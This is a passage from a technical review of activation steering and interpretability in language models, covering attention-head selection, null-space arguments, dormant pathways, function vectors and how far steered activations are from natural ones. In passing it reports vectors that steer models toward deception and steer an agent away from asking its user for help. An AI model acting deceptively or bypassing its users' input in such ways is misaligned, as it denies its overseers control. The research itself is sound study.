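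This method scores each head by its effect on a whole written response, whereas earlier studies often relied on a single telltale word. It then ranks the heads by this effect and steers the top few percent together.

The chosen heads were compared with probe-selected and random heads over 120 combinations of strength and number of heads. A reply counted as a success only if a judge model gave it full marks for showing the behavior, staying on topic and being fluent. The table shows results averaged over the nine pairings of model and behavior.

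| How they steered | Heads chosen by patching | Heads chosen by probes | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the difference in means | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Overwriting with the scaled average from contrasting prompts | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Trained edit | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| All three | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

Heads chosen by patching beat random heads with every kind of edit, but the gap shrinks from 0.20 for plain addition to 0.08 for the trained edit. For each kind of edit, the researchers also made 18 comparisons, each testing the causal methods against probes or random choice in one model and task. At least one causal method did significantly better in 94% of the comparisons with the difference in means, but in only 44% with the trained edit. This agrees with Wang and Veitch's result. Training can find an effective vector at a mediocre location, while a simple average depends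 more on choosing a head that already carries the relevant signal.

The result looks more favorable to localization than the one for facts, probably because patching and steering match more closely here. Patching measures what happens when a head's output moves toward its value on the contrasting prompt, and steering then moves the same output in the same direction. The ranking predicts sufficiency because it already tests for it, but it doesn't show whether the model needs those heads to write verse or to refuse.

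Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also ranked heads by setting each one to zero, and steering the top-ranked heads did no better than steering random ones (0.26 against 0.27). This isn't a clean test of necessity, because they zeroed the heads on prompts where the behavior was absent. But it shows that two causal rankings of the same heads can lead to quite different choices of where to steer.

Some behaviors hardly depended on the choice of heads. Steering a random 3% of heads was enough to make a model criticize the poem every time, whereas producing verse required a small, specific set. The researchers measured these rates on the same 50 prompt pairs per task that they had used to choose heads and build vectors. On new prompts, their best settings succeeded 40% to 80% of the time for refusal, 20% to 80% for verse and 10% to 30% for criticism.

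Steering every head at once with an unscaled vector worked as well as steering the selected heads in some models and tasks, though it sometimes made replies less fluent or less relevant. It did little damage to scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Steering the smallest sets of selected heads tended to lower those scores the most, perhaps because a few heads must be steered much more strongly to have the same effect.

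## Different steering vectors with the same effect

Quite different vectors at the same layer can change a model's behavior in the same way, as the 11 refusal directions did. The vectors may differ only in a part that has no effect on later layers, or they may affect later layers differently and still produce the same behavior. In either case, steering successfully with one vector doesn't show that the model itself uses that direction.

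### The null-space argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from the fact that a small edit changes the model's logits roughly in proportion to its size:

change in logits ≈ αJv

Here J is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each logit changes with each number in the residual stream. If Jv₀ = 0, adding v₀ to the stream changes no logit. The set of all such vectors is the null space of J, and adding any of them to a steering vector makes no difference:

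J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

For example, if the stream had three numbers and the later layers used only the first two, then (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) would steer identically, although their cosine similarity is 0.20. The third number could take any value, so infinitely many vectors would have the same effect. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when different values predict the same data, and Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that steering vectors are non-identifiable from behavior.

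The ambiguity is limited, since all the vectors in the example share (1, 0), the part that the later layers use. There may also be no null space. The vocabulary has far more entries than the residual stream has dimensions, so every direction could affect some logit. Venkatesh and Kurapath accept this in principle but argue that in practice the logits respond to far fewer directions. Later layers probably do respond only weakly to many directions, which would make many vectors nearly equivalent.

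Behavioral tests add a further ambiguity because they usually reduce a text to a single score. If small edits change a formality score in proportion to their size, one direction raises the score fastest, and every direction at right angles to it leaves the score unchanged. In a 4,096-dimensional stream, vectors can therefore differ in 4,095 dimensions and still produce the same score, even if they make the model write different texts.

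### The tests on five traits

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their argument on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B with five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness). For each trait, they computed a difference-in-means vector at a middle layer, added a random vector orthogonal to it, and scored the texts the model wrote with and without the addition. They report the gap as Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) and treat values under 0.2 as negligible. The mean d was 0.119 in one model and 0.131 in the other. They also compared vectors from two extraction methods and found cosine similarities from −0.54 to +0.32, yet d stayed below 0.27.

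These results are weaker evidence for a null space than they appear. The random vectors in the main test had length 1, and the paper doesn't report the length of the steering vectors. If a steering vector has length 10, adding a perpendicular unit vector gives a sum whose cosine similarity to the original is 0.995, so the two would steer alike whether or not a null space exists. In a version of the experiment with three traits, the researchers chose the size of the addition so that the sum was about as long as the original vector. This also keeps the addition small, because a perpendicular addition a seventh as long as the original already makes the sum 1% longer.

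An appendix reports a test with additions as long as the steering vector. They moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as steering had, whereas a vector in the null space wouldn't have moved them at all. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize a different ratio, which divides this shift by the distance between the logits under the steering vector and those under a random vector of equal length. This ratio was below 1 in every case. However, replacing one vector with another at right angles to it is a larger edit than adding the second to the first, by a factor of √2. If later layers responded equally to all directions, the ratio would therefore be about 0.71. It ranged from 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen and from 0.47 to 0.68 in Llama. The Llama result indicates that later layers respond more to the steering vectors than to random ones, but not that they ignore the random ones.

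The comparison of extraction methods avoids the problem of small additions, since vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 are very different. But two vectors also get the same score when neither changes the trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath state that steering shifted behavior as intended. The three-trait version casts doubt on this, because the random vector alone was 95.6% to 101.5% as effective as the steering vector. A random vector in the null space would have had no effect, and random vectors did very little in most of the experiments described earlier. More likely, steering hardly changed the scores. The researchers themselves attribute some of their figures to scores near the top of the scale.

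The argument also needs one null space that holds for every prompt, but J changes with the prompt. Suppose the output depends only on the first number in the stream for one prompt and only on the second for another. Then (0, 1) has no effect on the first prompt and (1, 0) has none on the second, but every nonzero vector affects at least one of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath recognize that more prompts could shrink the shared null space in this way, but they assume that all prompts use the same dimensions. To support this, they measured how many dimensions of the stream varied noticeably over 200 prompts and found 57 to 63 of 4,096 in Llama and 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen. If each prompt supplied one activation, the measurement couldn't have found more than 199 dimensions.

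A dimension along which activations don't vary may still affect the output when an experimenter changes it. The researchers acknowledge that they did not verify that these dimensions form the null space of J. On prompts with new topics and genres, most differences were small, but d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the original kind of prompt. They attribute this to noisy classifiers, which may be right, but that explanation isn't evidence that the vectors are equivalent. The algebra is sound where a null space exists, but the experiments provide little evidence that a large one exists.

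### Hundreds of vectors that make a model write code

*I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, a forum post from a 2024 research program, describes a case that a null space doesn't easily explain. The experimenter started with a vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in code when added at layer 8, then trained a new vector, orthogonal to the first, to reproduce its effect on the activations at layer 16. Repeating this, with each new vector orthogonal to all the earlier ones, gave more than 800 vectors that mostly produced code. The residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, so it can contain at most 2,048 mutually orthogonal vectors.

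Averaging these vectors gave evidence against the idea that they share a part r that the later layers use and differ only in parts that have no effect. If they did, the average of any group would contain r. The average of N orthogonal vectors of length L has length L/√N, so each vector would have to be at least √N times as long as r, or about 28 times for 800 vectors. The vectors were much longer than the original, which had a length of 7. But the average of the first 20 should have made the model write code, and it didn't. Averaging the first two worked only some of the time.

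It seems more likely that the vectors push the activations in different ways, each of which produces code only at high strength. When the experimenter shortened some of them to the original's length, the model answered normally. The post considers whether the model might store a common concept such as code redundantly, or whether the vectors might be artificial inputs that the model never produces itself, but it doesn't fully endorse either explanation.

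### Dormant pathways

Patching takes its values from real runs, but patching only one direction can still produce an activation that no prompt would. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with two coordinates. The first differs between two prompts, but no later component uses it. Later components use the second, which has the same value on every prompt.

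Let the activation be (0, 0) on one prompt and (2, 0) on the other, and let the output equal coordinate 2. Patching the whole activation from the second prompt into the first gives (2, 0), and the output stays at 0. Now patch only along r̂ = (1, 1)/√2. The component along r̂ is 0 on the first prompt and √2 on the second, so the patched activation is

(0, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1)

and the output changes to 1. The direction combines the difference between the prompts, which comes from coordinate 1, with an effect on the output, which comes from coordinate 2. Patching along either coordinate alone does nothing. Makelov and colleagues call coordinate 2 dormant, since it can change the output but normally doesn't, and they call the result an interpretability illusion.

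Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT2-small on the IOI task, where the model must predict the correct one of two names. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about the position of the repeated name, and the name movers in later layers use it to predict the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them, and earlier work had found that it contributed little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, an optimization method, to find the direction in the MLP's neuron activations that changed the answer most when they patched it between prompts with the names in different orders. They did the same for the residual stream after layer 8.

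The table shows how much of the logit margin between the correct and wrong names each patch removed, and how often the model then chose the wrong name. Values above 100% mean the average margin reversed. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on anything later. The "used part" of a direction is what remains after removing the part that the next step ignores.

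| Patch | Margin removed | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its used part alone | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its used part alone | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly helped the model, but patching one direction inside it removed nearly half the margin. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers dropped the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output. The direction in the residual stream kept its effect under the same test. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to this illusion and that MLP layers between two communicating components are likely to contain such directions.

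Adding the steering vector (0, 1) to the activation (0, 0) produces the same effect more directly, without using coordinate 1. The difference in means would not produce this vector, because coordinate 2 never varies and so its difference is zero. An optimized edit, such as those of Wang and Veitch, could find it. Makelov and colleagues also show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one change to the weights, so a rank-one change can work through a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact. This may be why Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing did not predict where editing a fact would succeed.

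### Whether the pathway is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of distributed alignment search, object to the word "illusion". They argue that the phenomenon is a fact about the geometry of representations that interpretability methods ought to find.

Their main example is a toy network from the original paper that turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. Makelov and colleagues regard the third number as the one that truly carries the signal. Patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output to 5. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead gives the hidden numbers (3, 2, 1) and also changes the output to 5, through the dormant second number.

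Wu and colleagues applied the used-part check to the true direction, (0, 0, 1). Its used part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that alone gives an output of 1.8, only 20% of the full change from 1 to 5. The true direction therefore fails a check it should pass. This result depends on leaving the used part unscaled. Scaled to length one, as patching along a line normally requires, it gives the full output of 5, but so does the used part of the illusory direction, because the two used parts lie on the same line. Without scaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the true direction does. Neither version of the check can separate the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues had noted that rotating the hidden layer swaps the directions' roles, which makes the distinction artificial in the toy case.

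Activations vary along many directions that the next step ignores, so a direction the model really uses will often have an ignored part too. Losing some of the effect when that part is removed therefore does not prove an illusion.

Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT2-small weak. The MLP patches changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model solves 91.6% of the problems. In their own work on another model, the comparable rate was around 85%. They see the low rate as a failure to find any relevant structure. The original paper had argued that the logit margin is the better measure because several components share the signal, and three components that each removed half the margin would together reliably reverse the answer.

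Replacing the MLP's entire activation with its value on the other prompt hardly changed the model's preference. For localization, this result matters more than the label. Even if the direction is a real feature of the network's geometry, as Wu and colleagues maintain, its effect under patching doesn't show that the MLP carries the position signal in ordinary runs.

### Five trait vectors in a 35-billion-parameter model

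Several vectors with little in common can also change the same broad behavior. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, studied Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters per token. The model acted as an agent in 50 scenarios, where it could run code, search the web, handle files or ask the user for help. Yap trained classifiers on sparse autoencoder features and converted their weights into residual stream steering vectors for autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference.

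The largest cosine similarity between any two of the five vectors was 0.086. Yet all five, including the one meant to increase deference, made the model less likely to ask the user for help (d = 0.52 to 1.29). Without steering, these requests accounted for 78% of its tool calls. Yap concludes that all five vectors act mainly on a single "agency axis", the choice between acting and asking.

Some of this agreement comes from the measure, which counts a run as autonomous if the model never asks the user, even if it does nothing. The vectors for persistence and risk calibration had the largest effect, 1.29, but Yap classifies both as failures because they stopped the model from asking without making it act. At the setting reported for the risk vector, the model made no tool calls in 70% of the scenarios. The other three vectors replaced questions with actions, but the kinds of action differed.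 With the autonomy vector, 48% of tool calls ran code, and with the tool-use vector at a higher strength, 88% were web searches.

The low cosine similarities are also hard to interpret, as Yap acknowledges, because most of the vectors belong to different layers. Only the tool-use and risk vectors come from the same layer. Their similarity was −0.065, and their effects differed, since one led to more actions and the other only to fewer questions. Yap compared steered runs with unsteered ones, but random vectors of the same length would also have been a useful control, because any strong disturbance might weaken a habit as dominant as asking the user. At its most effective strength, the tool-use vector was 12.8 times the typical size of the stream. The study therefore shows that dissimilar edits can push an agent away from its default behavior, but gives weaker evidence that they act through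 a shared mechanism.

### Behaviors that steer poorly

Some behaviors hardly respond to steering. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B. A language model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the behavior.

| Kind of behavior | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
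| Misaligned behavior, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Social types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen dispositions the model already has but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. They added every vector at layer 15, so some of the low scores might improve at another layer. But layer choice doesn't explain every failure. Tan and colleagues, whose 2024 study Bas and Novak summarize, found many behaviors that didn't respond at any layer or strength, and some that moved in the opposite direction. Steering also lowered the average score for relevance to the question to 44.0, compared with about 80 for prompting.

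The same vector can also work on one prompt and fail on another. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that vectors built from seven kinds of prompt all had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely between examples and was often the opposite of the intended one.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied why some behaviors steer more reliably than others, using 36 sets of two-choice questions and Llama 2-7B-Chat. A steering vector is the average of the activation differences from individual contrast examples, and one predictor of reliability was how closely those differences agreed in direction. If two examples give the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), their average is (1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.98 to each. If they give (1, 0.2) and (−1, 0.2), the average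 is (0, 0.2), and the similarity is only 0.20, because the large components cancel and only the small shared component remains.

Another predictor of steering success was how well the positive and negative activations separated along the steering vector, relative to their spread. This is compatible with Bas and Novak's finding that the size of the difference between positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with success (r = −0.045), because separation also depends on spread. Two groups 10 apart are poorly separated if each has a spread of 20, while two groups 2 apart are well separated if each has a spread of 1. Good separation doesn't guarantee that steering will work, however. In Yap's study, the classifiers for risk calibration and tool use predicted their traits equally well from the same layer, but only the tool-use vector led to more actions.

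Braun found that steering vectors made from different kinds of prompts pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, and tended to fail on the same behaviors. This suggests that reliability depends more on how the model represents a behavior than on the exact vector. Braun's explanation is that the model may not represent some behaviors linearly, so a single added vector is too simple to match them.

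A behavior that is hard to steer may therefore still have a compact implementation. Agarwal and colleagues attributed one failure to steer to redundancy across layers, but other causes would produce the same failure. Suppose a single number c in the residual stream controls a behavior, which occurs whenever c is at least 1 or at most −1. On prompts that show the behavior, c is 2 half of the time and −2 the other half, and on other prompts it is 0. The difference in means for c is then zero, so a steering vector built in the usual way, from that difference, would leave c unchanged, even though c alone determines whether the behavior occurs.

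## Comparing steering with the activations a model produces on its own

Since different vectors can steer a model to the same behavior, a vector that works may not resemble anything the model computes on its own. Researchers can check this by comparing the steered activation with the one the model produces when a prompt alone elicits the behavior. In-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, suits this comparison because an experimenter can ask the same question with correct examples, scrambled examples, or none.

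### Function vectors

A model that reads "hot → cold, big → small, early →" usually continues with "late". In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the part of the activations that represents the task rather than the answer. They averaged the residual stream at the last token of many prompts with antonym examples. They then added this average at layer 12 of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, while it read a single word without examples. The model gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time.

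They built a stronger vector from attention heads. For each head, they averaged its output at the last token over prompts with correct examples. They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, replaced the head's output with that average, and measured

effect = P(correct answer | shuffled examples, head replaced) − P(correct answer | shuffled examples)

Function vectors come from the ten heads, out of 448, with the largest average effect across all tasks. The function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task's prompts.

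Adding the function vector at layer 9 of 28 raised GPT-J's accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%, averaged over six tasks. Adding the layer's average activation instead gave 9.5%. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the function vector raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model answers correctly when given ten examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed "When I think of the word [query word], it usually means" with an antonym 67.7% of the time with the vector and 0.3% of the time without it.

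The function vector had much less effect when added in late layers. Todd and colleagues infer that it triggers computation in the layers that follow and doesn't perform the task itself. Finding the heads that transport the vector therefore doesn't locate the components that turn "early" into "late".

There is evidence that models rely on function-vector heads in ordinary runs. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) cites a comparison by Yin and Steinhardt across twelve models, in which these heads affected performance on prompts with examples more than induction heads did. Induction heads are usually credited with copying patterns from earlier in the text. The paper also reports that some function-vector heads support the task and others suppress it, so the summed vector mixes components with opposing effects.

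Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used an activation that the model had produced itself. They ran a model on a set of examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and stored the residual stream at the arrow at one intermediate layer. They then patched it into the same layer of a run that contained only the real query and an arrow. Because of the dummy query, the stored activation didn't depend on the real query and so couldn't contain its answer. Patching this activation at one layer and one position was sufficient to keep about 80% to 90% of the accuracy the models had with examples, while the same models without the patch reached only 10% to 20%. When the second run contained examples of a different task, the model mostly performed the patched task (77% to 95% of the time in three pairs of tasks).

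### An edit that the model computes from

In *Do Models Read What They Write?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) ask whether steering recreates a state that the model normally uses. They begin with a task for which they know exactly what using a state would look like.

Each prompt describes a walk among four cells, labeled 00, 01, 10 and 11, and each move flips one of the two digits. The state also includes a phase bit, 0 or 1, which depends on the order of the moves. Flipping the first digit and then the second leads to the same cell as the reverse order, but with the opposite phase bit. A state is written as the cell followed by the phase bit, as in 11|1. The task has two versions, Q8 and D8, which differ in how the moves change the phase bit. They are named after two mathematical groups with eight elements each.

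The team trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B in two ways. One copy learned to write only the final state, and the other learned to write the state after every move. In the main tests, the researchers supplied the written states up to and including the current one as part of the input. At the token for the current phase bit, they edited the residual stream at layer 12 of 28 and left the printed text unchanged. If s is the printed state and s̃ is the same cell with the opposite phase bit, the edit is

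x′ = x + Π(μ(s̃) − μ(s))

where μ is the average activation for each state and Π keeps only the part of the difference that lies in 16 chosen directions. This is a rank-16 edit. The printed state and the edited one lead to different next phase bits, so the model's next prediction reveals which of them it used.

The model trained to write every state followed the edited state on 80% of test items in Q8 and 91% in D8, while random edits of the same rank produced that answer about 2% of the time. In the original model and the one trained only on final states, the edit did no better than chance. A probe could read the phase bit at the edited token with perfect accuracy in all three models, as expected because the token itself was the phase bit, but only the model trained to write every state used it to compute the next state. The result was similar in a second model, Mistral-7B, where the rates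 were 93% and 94%, compared with 44% to 54% for the two control versions.

A fixed push toward one answer could produce some of the same results, so Shih and colleagues varied the move while keeping the edited state the same. Suppose that in cell 11 one move keeps the phase bit and another flips it. If the edit changes 11|1 to 11|0, a model that computes from the edited state should predict 0 after the first move and 1 after the second, whereas a fixed push toward 0 would give 0 both times. On a scale where a fixed push would score 0, the edits scored 0.57 in Q8 and 0.68 in D8. The edit therefore supplied a state that the model combined with the move to work out the answer.

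Another experiment replaced the constructed edit with an activation from a real occurrence of the opposite state in a different sequence, one whose next phase bit conflicted with the current move. The model followed the current move 80% of the time in Q8 and 90% in D8, and otherwise reproduced what had come next in the other sequence. In Q8, a single activation from a real run worked as well as the constructed edit.

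The effect was weaker in Q8 when the model wrote the states up to and including the edited one, instead of receiving them in the input. Its next prediction followed the edited state 66% of the time, below the 70% pass mark the researchers had set in advance, compared with 90% in D8. The final answer matched the edited state in 72% of cases in Q8 and 85% in D8. These figures include only runs with no mistake before the edit, which made up 46% of runs in Q8 and 77% in D8.

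### A compact variable with a distributed route

The phase bit occupies very few of the 3,584 dimensions. When Shih and colleagues reduced the number of directions in the edit, one direction was enough for the full effect in Q8 and two in D8. The first direction alone failed in D8 because later layers did not use it, even though the activations varied most along it.

The connections that read the variable are a separate matter. An attention edge is the information that one token position takes from another at a particular layer. To see which connections carried the edited bit to the prediction, the researchers ablated 38 candidates one at a time, mostly attention edges, and measured the change in

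score = P(follows edited state) − P(follows printed state)

In Q8, ablating a single edge at layer 22, from the phase-bit token to the position that predicts the next phase bit, lowered the score from 0.595 to 0.035, a drop of 94%. Restoring the edge brought the score back. Ablating a matched edge from the cell token left the score at about 0.59, and ablating any other candidate lowered it by at most 15%.

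In D8, the same edge was the strongest but removed only 24% of the score. The researchers therefore chose a set of four edges, at layers 19, 22, 23 and 25, and tested it on eight new samples and two they had used to choose the set. Ablating all four edges removed 68.7% of the score on average, so nearly a third of the effect must have traveled some other way. The four edges also overlap in function. In one sample, ablating the layer 23 edge alone did very little, but adding it to the other three raised the share of the score removed from 32.7% to 67.9%. A search that tested only single edges would have missed most of that edge's importance, as happens with the two parts of the either-or circuit.

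The four-edge route still had an unusually large effect. On the eight samples not used to select it, it lowered the score by an average of 0.532, compared with 0.055 for a typical set of four random edges. At least one random set lowered the score more, so the route is not demonstrably the best.

The 94% figure for Q8 also depends on where the scale starts. A score of 0 means that the model follows the edited state and the printed state equally often. After control edits, the model followed the printed state about 98% of the time, a score near −0.96, so an ablation that canceled the edit completely should have produced a strongly negative score. Shih and colleagues report that the model's ordinary predictions were still 82% and 79% correct on two samples without the edge. Apparently some of the edit's influence reaches the output by another route, and the model can often predict the next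 state without this edge, perhaps by working it out from the list of moves in the prompt.

The two versions show that a variable held in few directions isn't necessarily read through few connections. One or two directions were enough to hold the phase bit in both, but a single connection did most of the reading in one version, while at least four shared it in the other. The refusal directions may also have one reader or many.

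### Function vectors at natural size

Nobody knows the update rule for ordinary language tasks, but researchers can still compare a steering vector with the activation the model reaches on a correct prompt. Shih and colleagues did this with two unmodified models, each on one task. Qwen2.5-7B had to change present-tense verbs to past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B had to translate English words into Spanish. Each test prompt contained ten examples with shuffled answers, and a matching prompt had the same examples with the right answers.

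They built function vectors by the method of Todd and colleagues, then used separate prompts to choose the layer and strength at which each worked best. They added the vector at the last token of the shuffled prompt, after layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama. To measure its effect, they compared the log probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer from the same set, such as the past tense of a different verb, and calculated

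effect = (average gain in this margin from the edit) / (average gain from the reference)

The reference replaces the last token's activation after every remaining layer with the one from the correct prompt. Since this includes the last layer, whose output determines the next token, the reference was almost certain to work and is useful only for comparison. It worked on all 64 test prompts in both models.

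If steering recreated the model's own state at that layer, patching in the natural activation from the correct prompt at that layer only should also work. So should adding the function vector at the size of the natural change, which is the distance between the activations on the shuffled and correct prompts. The table shows both edits, along with several other directions scaled up to the size of the working function vector.

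| Edit at the chosen layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, working strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural activation patched in | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Natural change on the same prompt, enlarged | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural change on other prompts, enlarged | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Function vector for a different task, same size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
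| Random direction, same size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

At the strengths that produced the effect, the steering vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in activation in Qwen (210.8 compared with 2.74) and 26 times as long in Llama (20.2 compared with 0.78). Vectors scaled to natural size had almost no effect, and the natural activation also had almost none. The weak-input circuit behaved the same way, so the steering effect shows that later layers can respond to these vectors, but not that they do so on ordinary prompts.

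The equal-size controls gave different results in the two models. In Llama, only the function vector for the right task worked. The natural change failed even when enlarged 26 times, so the effective direction differs from the direction in which the model's own activation moves at that layer. In Qwen, the vector for a different task did at least as well as the right one, and so did both versions of the natural change. These four had overlapping confidence intervals, and all did better than the random direction. This may be because both answers in the comparison come from the same set. An edit that strengthens the link between a verb and its own forms would raise the margin without steering the model toward the past tense.

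Two more experiments ruled out simple explanations of the effect. In one, the researchers assigned the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels, then swapped the labels. The unedited models usually followed the new assignment, but the effect of steering didn't, so the vector isn't a general signal for "the correct answer". In the other, they added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving in place what the layers in between had written in response. For all 14 directions they tested, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector no earlier than about layers 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama. The early layers therefore don't seem to convert the vector into a task representation that persists without it. At the later depths, unrelated directions also began to affect the answer, so the experiment couldn't identify where the model had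 formed such a representation.

### What the natural activation may lack at that layer

Qwen's function vector came from heads in layers 16 to 18, and Llama's came from a single head in layer 13, but the researchers added the vectors after layers 7 and 8. Patching in the natural activation may have failed because, in an ordinary run, the activation at that depth can't yet contain those heads' output.

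On this account, the function vector adds a signal that the model's own heads would write later, but adds it earlier and at a much larger size. The subtraction experiment is compatible with this account, since the vector had to remain in the residual stream until after the layers where those heads write. The Llama results also fit fairly well. In Qwen, a vector built for a different task also worked, which suggests that a less specific effect is involved too. Shih and colleagues don't claim to know how the later layers use the vector.

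The depth also explains why this result doesn't contradict that of Hendel and colleagues, who found a natural activation that worked at one layer. They chose the layer where patching worked best, whereas Shih and colleagues chose the layer where steering worked best. Since a patch after the last layer would reproduce the correct prompt's prediction of the next token, the natural activation must become sufficient somewhere between layer 7 or 8 and the end, and testing the patch at every layer would show where. The current result shows only that the layer where a vector steers best need not be one where patching in the model's own activation is enough to make it perform the task.

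The task may also be spread over several token positions. Shih and colleagues changed the activation only at the last token, so the earlier positions still held activations from the shuffled examples. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) found that patching the last position worked as well as real examples on a task that drew on the model's knowledge, if the activation came from a prompt with at least three examples. But on a task where the model had to infer a rule for sorting items into categories, the same patch left accuracy near the 50% expected from guessing.

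Function vectors also depend on the position they are extracted from. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that they tend to work only when extracted at the colon just before the answer, and that attempts to use them in Gemma 3 models failed.

An enlarged vector may still act through parts that the model normally uses. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested this in Gemma 2 2B on two patterns, ABA, in which the third item repeats the first, and ABB, in which it repeats the second. Without examples, the model completed 1% of the ABA sequences and 11% of the ABB sequences correctly. Adding a function vector at 25 times its original size raised accuracy to 86% and 89%, while random vectors of the same length lowered it to 0.5%.

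The experimenters then ablated heads while the vector was present. Without nine heads that normally read out the answer, accuracy fell to 13% on ABA and 29% on ABB. Without seven heads that normally supply the signal, it fell to 65% on ABA and stayed at 89% on ABB. The vector could therefore partly or fully replace the heads that supply the signal, but not the heads that read it. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the behavior alone, but it is not conclusive, because setting the read-out heads to zero might prevent the model from answering correctly whatever the source of the signal.

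For each model, Shih and colleagues used one task and one layer, chosen because steering worked there. The task, layer and steering strength all differ between the models, so the contrast between Qwen and Llama may not reflect a general difference between them. The phase-bit experiments used a model trained to write out its state at a known token, which gives the edit an obvious target that an ordinary language task may not have.

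### Distance from natural activations

Shih and colleagues call the steered activations unnatural, meaning only that the added vector is much longer than the matching natural change. They didn't estimate how far these activations are from any the model could produce on its own, across all prompts.

Requiring a steered activation to exactly match one the model produces on its own would be too strict. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that if the model's parameters and the steering vector are random, the probability that a steered activation equals the activation on any other prompt is zero, and argues that this also holds for trained models. The theorem gives little information about how far the steered activation is from those other activations. Prompts of finite length can be listed one after another, so their activations are separate points in a continuous space,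 and a random vector will almost surely miss all of them even if it lands very close to one. Similarly, a number picked at random between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a fraction.

The difference between steered and natural activations matters when it affects later computation. Grant, Han and colleagues (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, 2025) show that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range. They call the shift harmless when it lies along directions that don't affect later layers, and "pernicious" when it activates pathways that are inactive on ordinary inputs, like the one Makelov and colleagues found in GPT2-small. They reduce the risk by penalizing edits that move activations away from natural ones.

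Telling the two kinds of shift apart is harder. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that Grant and colleagues left this problem open, and in a real network nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason. The phase-bit task avoids this because its rule is known, so an edit that gets the right answer by the wrong means should fail when the move changes.

Some edits stay close to natural activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studied how Gemma 3 states its confidence in an answer and compared three kinds of edit (steering, patching and noising) with the ordinary variation between 3,000 trials. After every edit, the activation had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the original and between 0.91 and 1.10 times its length. The paper concludes that this is well within natural variation. The lengths support that conclusion, but a similarity just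 above 0.99 would be unusually low, because 90% of natural pairs had similarities between 0.997 and 1.000. Cosine similarity also does little to distinguish activations here, since even unrelated trials score 0.997.

A control position in the same study gives stronger evidence against general disruption as the cause. When the researchers made the same edits one token later, the activations moved about as far from their natural values, but the model's stated confidence changed much less. General disruption would probably have had a similar effect at both positions.

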